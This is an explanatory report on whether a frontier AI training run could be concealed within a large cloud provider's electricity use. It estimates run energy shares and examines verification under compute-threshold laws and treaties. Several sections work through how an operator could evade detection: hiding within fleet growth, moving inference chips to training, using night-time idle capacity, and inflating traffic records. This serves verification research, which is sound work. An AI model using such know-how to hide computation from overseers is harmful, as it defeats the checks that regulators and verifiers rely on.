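# Concealing an AI training run within a large cloud provider's total electricity use

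## Training runs, electricity loads and the problem of verification

Hyperscalers are companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, that run very large data centers in many places. Each uses several gigawatts of electricity around the clock, some of it to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some governments now attach legal duties to the largest training runs, and researchers have proposed treaties that would limit them. Both kinds of rules depend on declarations, in which a company or its government reports the large runs that took place. In verification, an outside party (the verifier) checks that the declaration made by the company running the data center (the operator) is true and complete. Electricity is one of the few things a verifier can measure without relying on the operator's word. A run missing from the declaration might show up in the electricity data, or the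 provider's ordinary consumption might hide it.

### What the machines do

A provider's fleet consists of all the data centers and chips it uses, owned or leased. Ordinary servers run websites, databases, email and the software of customers who rent machines by the hour. Other racks hold storage and network switches. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Every site also has chillers, pumps, fans and transformers, which use power but do no computing. A meter at the edge of the site measures the combined electricity use of all this equipment.

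Outside AI developers rent accelerators by the thousand, so a training run in a large cloud provider's data center may belong to a customer. When someone breaks a rule on rented machines, a verifier has to work out whether the provider or its customer is to blame, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among the unsettled problems.

Training builds or changes a model. A large run uses thousands of accelerator chips on a single job, and they work in step, so every chip waits for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a repeating cycle with two phases. In the first phase, which takes a lot of power, the chips pass a batch of data forward and then backward through the model to work out how each of its numerical parameters should change. In the second, which takes much less, they exchange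 and combine their results. Each cycle lasts about a second, and a frontier-scale run (one about as large as the largest known at the time) goes on for months.

Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. The chips process the prompt in a short burst of heavy computation and then generate the answer piece by piece. Requests join and leave the batch at every step, so inference has no regular rhythm. The same accelerators can usually do both training and inference. The boundary between the two has also blurred, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. The model generates many trial answers, and the developer's software updates the model according to how good they were.

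### Power, energy and two ratios

Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and drawing one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s, an NVIDIA accelerator, draws about 10 MW. Training a model there for 90 days at that power would use 10 × 24 × 90 = 21,600 MWh.

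Suppose the facility belongs to a provider whose whole fleet averages 1,000 MW, a round figure below what the real hyperscalers use. The run's power share, measured while it is running, is 1%. The provider uses 8.76 million MWh over the year, so the run's energy share is about 0.25%. The energy share is four times smaller because the annual total includes the nine months when the run was not operating.

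Converting a meter reading into an amount of computing takes two ratios. The first, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computers in the 10 MW facility use 8 MW, its PUE is 1.25. A verifier who reads only the meter at the site boundary must divide by PUE to find how much energy the computers used, and PUE varies with the weather and the load.

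The other ratio is utilization, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) defines as the operations in the declared work divided by the most the machine could have done in the same period and number format. A chip's peak speed depends on the format. NVIDIA's older A100, for example, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A chip can be busy all day at low utilization, since it may spend much of its time waiting for data.

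### Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

Rules on large training runs usually measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a duty or a ban applies. That number is a total, like energy in megawatt-hours, whereas a chip's speed in FLOP per second is a rate, like power in megawatts.

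The most common threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilization would need about 290 days to reach it. Drawing 10 MW, they would use about 69,000 MWh. Ten times as many chips would draw ten times the power and finish in about a month, using the same total energy. Newer accelerators do more operations per unit of energy, so the electricity needed to reach a fixed threshold falls over time.

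In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until it was revoked in January 2025. States then adopted the threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, uses it to define a frontier model. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so splitting training into stages does not keep a model below the threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

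The Illinois General Assembly copied the definition almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From that date a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state, and from 2028 it must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework and transparency requirements, but does not measure the computation done on the developer's chips.

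New York's RAISE Act uses the 10^26 threshold too, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the core requirements of the three states as substantially the same. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that New York opened its portal on November 10, 2026, and that developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

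Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Proposed treaties would go beyond disclosure, and Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with outright prohibitions, at limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

None of this gives an official a way to check the count. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the California approach as leaving disclosure to the companies and giving public bodies the power to verify it. The statute does require California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027.

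### Why researchers turned to electricity

Training data and algorithms take up almost no space and leave few physical traces, but every computation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham call power the measurement most directly linked to computation, because the energy that goes into a machine limits how much computation it can do. A meter clamped around a supply cable is also separate from the chips and software that the operator controls.

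Wasil, Reed and colleagues include energy monitoring among the ten verification methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They class it as one of the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's consent. A state would obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then estimate the total energy reaching a data center, convert this into an approximate number of FLOP, and check whether the facility is larger than the agreement allows. As a precedent, they cite economics research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to see whether the growth figures were inflated.

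Wasil and colleagues thought such coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and that detecting unauthorized training runs might require more precise ones. They also named two kinds of evasion, masking a data center's energy use and placing the data center at a power plant.

The original proposal to monitor electricity use is best suited to finding a data center or estimating its size, and later work has mostly kept to that purpose. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include power monitoring, which the review classifies as a way to detect hidden capacity. Even for that purpose, the signal is ambiguous. Data centers appear in utility records as high, steady loads day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The size of a load does not show that it comes from AI either, because cryptocurrency mines can also be large. The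 US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such sites in the country, some with capacities as high as 500 MW.

### Undeclared sites and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways in which large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, can be missing from a declaration. An operator can have an undeclared cluster of AI chips, or it can use a declared cluster for an undeclared purpose. An undeclared cluster may stand alone in a secret building or sit inside a publicly known data center.

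Concealing a training run inside a hyperscaler is mainly a matter of undeclared use, since the site and its heavy power draw are already known. An unexplained 100 MW load in an empty valley is itself evidence, but a verifier expects that load at a declared AI campus and can't tell from it what the chips were doing. The same difficulty arises when an operator reports a training run as inference, because it has declared the chips, the building and the electricity and misreported only the work. Baker and colleagues treat false labelling as a failure of accuracy, separate from omission, but a total of megawatt-hours does little to expose either one.

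For this reason they prefer to account for AI chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier tests it, aiming to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred. Electricity data lacks such an audit of usage records. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to tell from power consumption alone what a chip is doing when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier.

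Researchers disagree about whether hidden sites or known ones are the bigger problem for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the search for hidden sites will fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, and that known sites are manageable because, in the worst case, someone can cut their power. Their argument assumes a strict regime, with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in every facility, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work. No hyperscaler operates under anything like that today. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. As long as nobody can account for the use of known data centers, a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of accelerators has little reason to build a secret data center.

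### Three observers

How much electricity data can show depends on who is looking at it.

Public annual reports typically give a company's total electricity use for the year. Permits and satellite images add limited information about individual buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers covers facilities that house only 15% of the total.

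An authority with utility meter data, such as an energy regulator, can track a single site's electricity use, usually at intervals of fifteen minutes to an hour. It can tell when a site grew and whether its load is flat, but it cannot distinguish between halls that share a meter. Power that a site generates for itself may never pass through the utility's meter.

A verifier with equipment on site can put its own meter on a rack or on the facility's power input and protect it against tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect a realistic agreement to allow about ten readings a second with this kind of access. In principle, that is fast enough to follow the once-a-second cycle of a training run, which doesn't show up in an hourly average.

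The same three positions exist under domestic law and under a treaty. Baker and colleagues allow for an operator that is a private company or a state, and Scher and Thiergart, who write mainly about an agreement between the United States and China, note that many of their methods would also serve domestic regulation. But a verifier gets into position differently in each case. A government can give its own regulator the power to demand meter readings and company records. A foreign state has to negotiate for them or spy, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that without cooperation it can learn about a rival's activity only in broad terms, such as its investment in power infrastructure. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computation if an agreement came into force today, but that about five years of serious effort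 could change that. A state that breaks a treaty may also be able to falsify its own utility's records, so a foreign verifier needs a meter it controls more than a domestic regulator does.

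## What share of a provider's electricity one frontier run takes

The largest training runs of 2025 drew up to about 150 MW each. Google as a whole averaged about 5,000 MW that year, so a 150 MW run on its fleet would have taken 3% of the company's power while it lasted and a little under 1% of its electricity for the year. The figure for Google is more reliable than the figure for the run, because Google publishes its total, while outsiders have to estimate a run's consumption from the size of the building or the amount of computation.

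### Two ways to estimate a run's energy

The simpler estimate multiplies a run's average power by its hours. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, and Epoch AI, has the best public figures for power. It puts frontier runs at 100 to 150 MW each in August 2025. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were at the top of that range. xAI trained them on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data center in Memphis, a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

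These numbers are capacities rather than meter readings. EPRI infers a run's power from the peak capacity of the servers and the building, and warns that a data center probably won't use its peak capacity around the clock. Many developers disclose too little for even this kind of estimate, but EPRI thought it unlikely that any model released by the time of its report had needed substantially more power than the two Grok models. Epoch AI reports that many runs now last more than 100 days. A run that averaged 150 MW for 100 days would use 150 × 24 × 100 = 360,000 MWh, or 0.36 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh).

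The other method starts from the computation:

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization) × power per accelerator

The division gives the time a single accelerator would need to do the whole job. The power per accelerator has to include its share of the power used by the server, the network and the cooling, or the result covers only the chips.

Training Grok 4, for example, took about 5 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run needs 1.25 × 10^12 seconds of accelerator time, or 347 million accelerator-hours (one accelerator allocated for one hour). At 1.4 kW per accelerator, it uses 0.49 TWh.

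Those hours, spread over 100,000 chips, come to 145 days at 140 MW, which is consistent with a site with a 150 MW peak and a run of more than 100 days. But this check is weak, because the power per chip and the chip count describe the same site in both methods and the 40% utilization is an assumption. The run would have used 0.65 TWh at 30% utilization and 0.39 TWh at 50%.

The 1.4 kW is uncertain too. Dividing Colossus's peak capacity by 100,000 chips gives 1.5 kW per chip, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s gives 1 kW, which would cut the estimate to 0.35 TWh. Cooling makes little difference among the hyperscalers because their PUEs are close, at 1.09 for Google, 1.08 for Meta and 1.14 for Amazon's cloud business. It would matter more at an average data center, which had a PUE of 1.54 in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey. If the 1.4 kW assumes cooling as efficient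 as Google's, the same chips at an average site would have used 0.69 TWh.

The estimate of a run's energy does not depend on the number of chips. xAI later doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs, and EPRI could not establish how many were running when the company trained Grok 4. Using all 200,000 instead of 100,000 would have halved the run's length and doubled its power, so the energy would have been the same. An outsider can therefore estimate a run's energy fairly well and still be wrong by a factor of two about its power.

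### From energy to a share

The length of a run links its power share, measured while it operates, to its energy share of the annual total:

energy share = (run's power × 24 × days) ÷ (provider's power × 24 × 365) = power share × days ÷ 365

A 100-day run's share of a provider's annual energy is about 27% of its share of the provider's power, because it lasts 100 of 365 days. A 300 MW run on Google's 2025 fleet would take 300 ÷ 5,000 = 6% of the power. It would use 0.72 TWh, which is 6% × 100 ÷ 365 = 1.6% of the year's energy. A 1 GW run of the same length would use 2.4 TWh, taking 20% of the power and 5.5% of the year's energy.

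The formula is exact only if the provider's average power during the run equals its average for the whole year, and at a fast-growing company it doesn't. If Google's consumption grew smoothly through 2025 at its annual rate of 37%, it averaged about 4.4 GW over the first 100 days and 5.6 GW over the last 100. The same 300 MW run would have had a power share of 6.8% at the start of the year and 5.4% at the end, though its share of the annual energy would have been 1.7% in either case.

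Whether the run crosses the end of a reporting year has a larger effect. A run that begins in November and ends in February splits its energy use evenly between two calendar-year totals, so unexplained consumption is at most about 0.8% of either total. Some companies use a different fiscal year, such as Microsoft, whose year ends in June.

### What the four providers use

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the 5.0 GW average. Data centers used about 42 TWh, and offices and other facilities used the rest. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, put the annual increase in Google's electricity demand at 37%, the largest load growth in the company's history. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives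 44.0 TWh for all the energy, including fuel, used by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is consistent with 43.6 TWh of electricity.

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists 37,026,353 MWh for the year to June 2025, an average of 4.2 GW and 24% more than the year before. That year ended six months before Google's, so the two totals are not quite comparable. If growth continued at the same rate, Microsoft's figure for calendar year 2025 would be about 41 TWh.

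Meta used an estimated 24.9 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 2.8 GW on average. This estimate applies a reported 35% increase to the 2024 total of 18.4 TWh in Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Harder (2026) reported the increase in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*. Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, gives the same percentage and attributes the increase to new data centers.

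Amazon's electricity use is harder to estimate, and the best available method is to calculate it from water use. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) reports that Amazon's data centers withdrew 2.48 billion gallons of water in 2025, and Quartz (2026) gives their water use as 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 78 TWh for the year, or an average of 8.9 GW.

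That estimate is rough. Rounding in the 0.12 alone allows anything from 75 to 82 TWh, and the two water figures may not cover the same sites. The industry's usual water ratio also counts only the energy used by computing equipment. If Amazon's does too, the total must be multiplied by 1.14, the PUE Amazon publishes for its cloud business, which gives about 89 TWh. Accounts of Amazon's growth also conflict. New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) reports that electricity demand rose 35% in 2025, while Trellis describes a 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity, a different quantity that also reflects electric delivery vehicles and buildings.

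The table applies the formulas to 100-day runs at all four providers. Each cell gives the power share, then the energy share.

| Provider and year | Electricity | Average power | 150 MW run | 300 MW run | 1 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centers, 2025 (rough estimate) | 78 TWh | 8.9 GW | 1.7% / 0.5% | 3.4% / 0.9% | 11% / 3.1% |
| Google, 2025 | 43.6 TWh | 5.0 GW | 3.0% / 0.8% | 6.0% / 1.7% | 20% / 5.5% |
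| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 4.2 GW | 3.5% / 1.0% | 7.1% / 1.9% | 24% / 6.5% |
| Meta, 2025 (estimate) | 24.9 TWh | 2.8 GW | 5.3% / 1.4% | 11% / 2.9% | 35% / 9.6% |

Only the 150 MW column matches the runs developers are thought to have done in 2025. The larger runs would come in later years, when the fleets will be larger too.

### Comparing runs and fleets from the same year

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centers. EPRI estimates that the training cluster drew 22 MW and dates the training to early 2023. Microsoft's electricity use averaged 2.7 GW in the fiscal year covering that date, so the cluster drew about 0.8% of the company's average power. Two years later, a 150 MW run would have been 3.5% of Microsoft's average. The share rose because the largest runs had grown about sevenfold while the company's electricity use had grown by 57%.

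Epoch AI finds that the power draw of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year. Starting from 150 MW in 2025, that trend gives 330 MW in 2026, so the 300 MW example is a fair stand-in for a current run, although it comes from a projection. If Google's electricity use grows by 37% again, its average draw in 2026 will be 6.8 GW. A 330 MW run would then use 4.8% of that power and, if it lasted 100 days, 1.3% of the year's energy. Comparing a 2026 run with Google's 2025 electricity use would overstate its share by more than a third.

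The same correction matters more for the gigawatt run. On these trends, the largest runs reach 1 GW in late 2027. Google's average power use would have passed 10 GW by then, so the run would take about 9% of it instead of 20%. By 2028, a 1.6 GW run would take about 12% of a 12.8 GW fleet.

The estimate becomes unreliable after that. For 2030, Epoch AI forecasts runs of 4 to 16 GW but is not certain that companies could supply that much power to one run. If Google's electricity use grew 37% a year, it would average 24 GW by then, and one run could take anywhere from a sixth to two-thirds of it. A single growth rate is also unreliable that far ahead. In Louisiana alone, Harder reports, the utility Entergy is pursuing gas-fired units totaling more than 5,200 MW to serve Meta's data centers, nearly twice Meta's average power use across the company in 2025.

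If the trends hold, the largest run's share of a provider's electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A run at a fixed legal threshold takes a shrinking share. With the assumptions used for Grok 4, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP needs 0.097 TWh, which is 0.22% of Google's electricity in 2025. Google's published total of 43.6 TWh is rounded to the nearest 0.1 TWh, which is about as much as the run needs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Google's consumption has been rising at a similar rate. If both trends continue, the threshold run's share would nearly halve every year, to about 0.06% in 2027.

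A run at the 10^26 threshold already uses only about a quarter as much energy as the 150 MW example, and the gap is widening. A verifier enforcing the threshold therefore has to detect a much smaller signal than one looking for the world's largest run.

### Runs and annual growth

A run also has to stand out against the provider's growth. Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. A 100-day run would be 3% of that increase at 150 MW, 6% at 300 MW and 20% at 1 GW. The increase equals about 1.35 GW of average power, or 26 MW added each week, so Google's ordinary expansion adds the equivalent of a 150 MW run in six weeks.

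Amazon may be growing even faster. It reported adding over 1.2 GW of data center capacity in the last three months of 2025, according to ESG Dive, or about 13 MW a day. At that rate, Amazon would install enough capacity for a 150 MW run in less than two weeks, although capacity is not the same as consumption.

Outsiders could detect a run despite large growth if they could predict that growth precisely. Google used about 31.8 TWh in 2024, so each percentage point of growth in 2025 added 0.32 TWh. To notice an extra 0.36 TWh, an analyst would have had to know the expected growth rate to within about one point. Published figures for past growth barely agree that closely. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the growth in Google's data center electricity use at 38.4%, New Project Media puts it at almost 39%, and the company's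 figure of 37% covers all its electricity use.

Microsoft's electricity use grew by 26%, 33%, 30%, 27% and 24% in the five fiscal years from 2021 to 2025. An analyst who expected the 2024 growth rate to repeat in 2025 would have predicted 37.8 TWh, which is 0.73 TWh more than the actual total. That error is about the energy a 300 MW run would use in 100 days. The forecast would not have revealed a hidden run of that size, since the total could have included one and still come in below the forecast.

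These comparisons all assume that the run adds its full energy use to the provider's total, but a run on chips that were already busy may add much less.

### The share of the provider's AI chips

Much of a hyperscaler's electricity goes to ordinary servers, storage and networks, which can't train a frontier model. A run's share of the electricity used by accelerators is therefore several times larger than its share of the total. None of the four hyperscalers publishes how much electricity its accelerators use, so an estimate has to start from world averages. According to International Energy Agency figures presented by Our World in Data, all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, and those focused on AI used 155 TWh, about a third.

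If AI used a third of the electricity in Google's data centers, it drew about 1.5 GW on average. A 150 MW run would have taken 10% of that, compared with 3% of the company's total. A 300 MW run would have taken 20% of the AI electricity. A 1 GW run would have needed 65%, which is another reason to think a run that large belongs to a later year.

Google probably devotes more of its electricity to AI than the average data center operator does. S&P Global notes that Google's data centers have more than doubled their electricity consumption since 2022. If AI accounts for most of that growth, it uses about half of the total, or 2.4 GW, and the 150 MW run's share of Google's AI electricity use falls to 6%.

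On the other hand, the world average may be too high. The agency's 155 TWh equals an average draw of 17.7 GW worldwide. EPRI estimated US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that the United States has half the world's capacity, which would put the world total at only 10 GW. The agency counts AI-focused data centers, which is probably a broader category than the one EPRI measured. At 10 GW, AI would take 18% of Google's data center electricity, and a 150 MW run would take 17% of Google's AI power. A tenth is a reasonable central estimate of the run's share of that AI power, with a range of about 6% to 17%.

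Training shares those chips with the company's other AI work. Epoch AI describes AI power as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If that held at Google, training would have had about 0.5 GW in 2025, and a single 150 MW run would have used nearly 30% of it, or nearly 60% for a 300 MW run. Developers do not divide their fleets so neatly, and the split was changing fast, but these figures suggest that a run which is hard to see in the company's total electricity use would be one of the largest items in a complete account of its accelerators.

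### Smaller providers and single-purpose campuses

A run is easier to see when the provider uses less electricity overall. Meta used 7.2 TWh in 2020, an average of about 0.8 GW. For a provider of that size today, a 150 MW run would equal 18% of average power and, over 100 days, 5% of annual electricity use.

A run can also be a larger share of the measured electricity when a verifier can see only part of a large provider's fleet. S&P Global (2026) calculates that data centers Microsoft owns account for about 43% of its electricity, with much of the rest used in leased buildings. The owned sites together average about 1.8 GW, so a 150 MW run in one of them would take 8% of their power, compared with 3.5% of the company's. A verifier who could see only the owned sites would miss a run in a leased building.

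One frontier run can account for most of a single site's electricity use. Meta lists the annual electricity use of 18 data centers that it owned in 2024. The largest, in Prineville, Oregon, averaged 197 MW, and only one other, in Altoona, Iowa, averaged more than 150 MW. A 150 MW run would have equaled three-quarters of Prineville's average draw, and a 300 MW run would have exceeded that of any site on the list.

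Colossus is the extreme case. xAI built it for AI, and at 100,000 chips a single run could use nearly the whole site, so its share of the site's power would be close to 100%. Its share of the site's annual energy then depends only on how long it lasts. If the site's load is constant, a 100-day run would use 27% of the year's energy, and other runs, experiments or inference would use the rest. Such a load also stands out locally. EPRI notes that the cluster drew 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand.

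A frontier run may take a smaller share of the power at larger planned campuses than at Colossus. Epoch AI gives a planned capacity of 1.2 GW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where a 300 MW run would take a quarter of the power. It estimated 3.3 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest planned site it knew of. If current trends continued, the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. Epoch AI expected Fairwater to have about twice that capacity, so such a run would leave about half the campus free for other work.

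## Moving chips from inference to training

A provider that wants to train a model doesn't have to install new accelerators. It can take some that are already serving users and give them a different job. A new cluster adds its whole power draw to the provider's load. Chips that were running inference already drew much of that power, so reassigning them changes the load only by the difference between the two kinds of work:

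change in power = number of chips × (training power − inference power) × PUE

The two power terms are averages per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power, and PUE accounts for cooling. The result is usually much smaller than the run's own consumption, and is negative on some measurements.

### What each kind of work draws

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, measured the power use of H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference. Each server they tested had four H100s and two CPUs, with maximum power ratings totalling 3,520 W. They read the chips' power ten times a second through the manufacturers' monitoring software, which has an error of about 5% for the GPUs. The readings exclude cooling and other equipment. The team then used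 the measured profiles to simulate a year at two sites, a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning and a 1 MW site serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| State of a four-H100 server | Power | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.42 kW | 12% |
| Training and fine-tuning (simulated site, all servers in use) | about 2.5 kW | 70–73% |
| Serving a heavy stream of requests | 2.8–2.9 kW | 80–82% |
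| Stress tests of GPUs and processors, added together | about 3.5 kW | 98% |

In these tests, a busy inference server drew more power than a training server, partly because the training jobs were not tuned to keep the chips busy. In the fine-tuning job, each GPU worked on one example at a time and moved data back and forth to the main processor's memory. The other job trained an image generator and kept stopping to test it, so the power drawn by 16 servers swung between about 12 and 48 kW. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would work harder to avoid such idle time.

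Two earlier studies summarized by Vercellino and colleagues found higher power draw during training. Latif and colleagues measured a peak of 8.4 kW on an eight-GPU H100 server during training, 82% of its rated power. Patel and colleagues studied language models in cloud data centers and found that training left only about 3% of power capacity unused, compared with about 21% for inference, because the chips all peak together during training. These figures are peaks, and a run's average draw is lower. An average of 85% of full load is a plausible assumption for a well-tuned frontier run, but the H100 site simulations suggest it would be nearer 70%.

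A chip's power draw also changes as it handles a request. It draws less power while generating an answer than while processing the prompt, because during generation it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *AIMeter* (2025) found that, for a small Llama model on an A800, an older NVIDIA accelerator, power during prompt processing peaked nearly 90 W above power during generation. On an H100, *From Servers to Sites* (2026) recorded power rising sharply as requests arrived, levelling off while the chip generated the answers and dropping as it finished them.

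The power gap between training and inference therefore depends on the product, the hardware and the model. A service that reads long documents and gives short replies will draw more power per chip than one that writes at length. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's newer B200, found that generation power stays flat, and that it stays below the chip's ceiling for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. A verifier can't apply the H100 figures to newer chips or TPUs without measuring again.

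### A worked example

A group of 100,000 accelerators might draw 130 MW at full load, including cooling. If they average 60% of full load while serving users and 85% while training, switching them to training raises their draw from 78 MW to 110.5 MW. This 32.5 MW increase would be an obvious 42% jump on a meter that covers only those chips, but it would add only 8% to the load of a campus averaging 400 MW and 0.65% to that of a 5 GW fleet.

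The next table replaces the assumed percentages with measured or simulated ones. "Occupied" is the share of servers handling requests, averaged over the year. At 60% occupancy, the simulated inference site drew 53% of its rated power, because idle servers still draw some power and busy ones don't reach their maximum.

| Before | After | Change | On a meter for those chips | Share of a 5 GW fleet |
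|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, 60% of full load (assumed) | Training, 85% (assumed) | +33 MW | +42% | 0.65% |
| Serving, 60% occupied (53% of full load) | Training, 70% | +22 MW | +32% | 0.4% |
| Serving, 80% occupied (66%) | Training, 70% | +5 MW | +6% | 0.1% |
| Serving, every server busy (80%) | Training, 70% | −13 MW | −13% | −0.3% |
| Idle (12%) | Training, 85% (assumed) | +95 MW | sevenfold | 1.9% |

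The 60% assumed for serving corresponds to a site about 70% occupied, which is plausible for a popular service. The increase could be larger if few people had been using the service. The simulated inference site drew 26% of its rated power when 20% of its servers were occupied. If the 100,000 accelerators went from that level to the 97% peak that Patel and colleagues' figure implies for training, they would add 92 MW, or 1.8% of the fleet. However, most of them would have been idle beforehand, and the calculation overstates the change because it treats a peak as an average.

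Over 100 days, the 33 MW increase adds 0.078 TWh, less than the 0.1 TWh to which Google rounds its published annual total. The increase equals about nine days of Google's ordinary growth in 2025. A new cluster running the same job would add 110 MW, more than three times as much.

Training on idle chips increases power use nearly as much as installing new ones, so an operator that does this loses most of the advantage of reassigning chips already running inference.

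### Daily load shape

Moving chips from inference to training changes the daily pattern of power use as well as the average. People use chatbots and coding assistants mostly when they are awake, so inference draws more power during the day than at night. Vercellino and colleagues based their simulated inference site on traffic patterns published by Microsoft's cloud business. Demand climbed after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. With 60% of the servers occupied on average, the site's peak was about one and a half times its mean. Training doesn't follow this daily cycle, so if a provider moved that site's chips to a long run, the nightly dip would disappear, and hourly data from a utility meter would be enough to show the change.

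But other things also flatten a load. When the same simulated site was 80% occupied, its peak was only 1.2 times its mean, because the servers were full for much of the day and could not draw more. A provider can also fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as processing a customer's archive of documents overnight. A flat load is therefore consistent with training but doesn't prove it. A daily rhythm doesn't rule out training either, since the simulated training site had one at moderate occupancy because the people who submit jobs keep office hours.

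A verifier that also knew how many requests the site received could do better than judging the shape by eye. *From Servers to Sites* predicts a server's power from its traffic, with a median energy error below 5% for most of the models tested that use all their parameters at once. Five percent of the 78 MW in the example is about 4 MW, well below the 33 MW that training would add. But the method needs the operator's traffic records, which an operator hiding a run has a reason to inflate.

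At least one company already routinely moves servers from inference to training at night. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said in early 2025 that it uses all its inference servers for users during the daytime peak, then reassigns some at night to research and training. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, its two main models occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 accelerators. The servers used number formats consistent with training, so switching a server between inference and training required no change of hardware.

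If all 278 servers stayed available around the clock, the dip in demand freed 18% of their time, or about 9,800 accelerator-hours a day. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the service cost $87,072 a day, which works out at $2 per accelerator-hour on DeepSeek's figures. At that rate, the idle time would have been worth nearly $20,000 a day, which is reason enough to use it. The outlet also mentioned night-time discounts, which are another way to use the idle time.

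DeepSeek's inference service was tiny compared with a hyperscaler's. A service with 100,000 accelerators and the same daily pattern would free about 440,000 accelerator-hours a day without taking anything from users. On the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, a run at the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million accelerator-hours, so it would take a little over five months of spare hours. This estimate is optimistic because a run that keeps gaining and losing chips wastes some of their time. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the extra power would average about 17 MW, or 0.35% of a 5 GW fleet.

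### Where the displaced users go

A training run that needs the chips all day displaces other users. What happens to those users' demand affects how much the provider's total electricity consumption changes, and it can leave evidence outside the electricity data.

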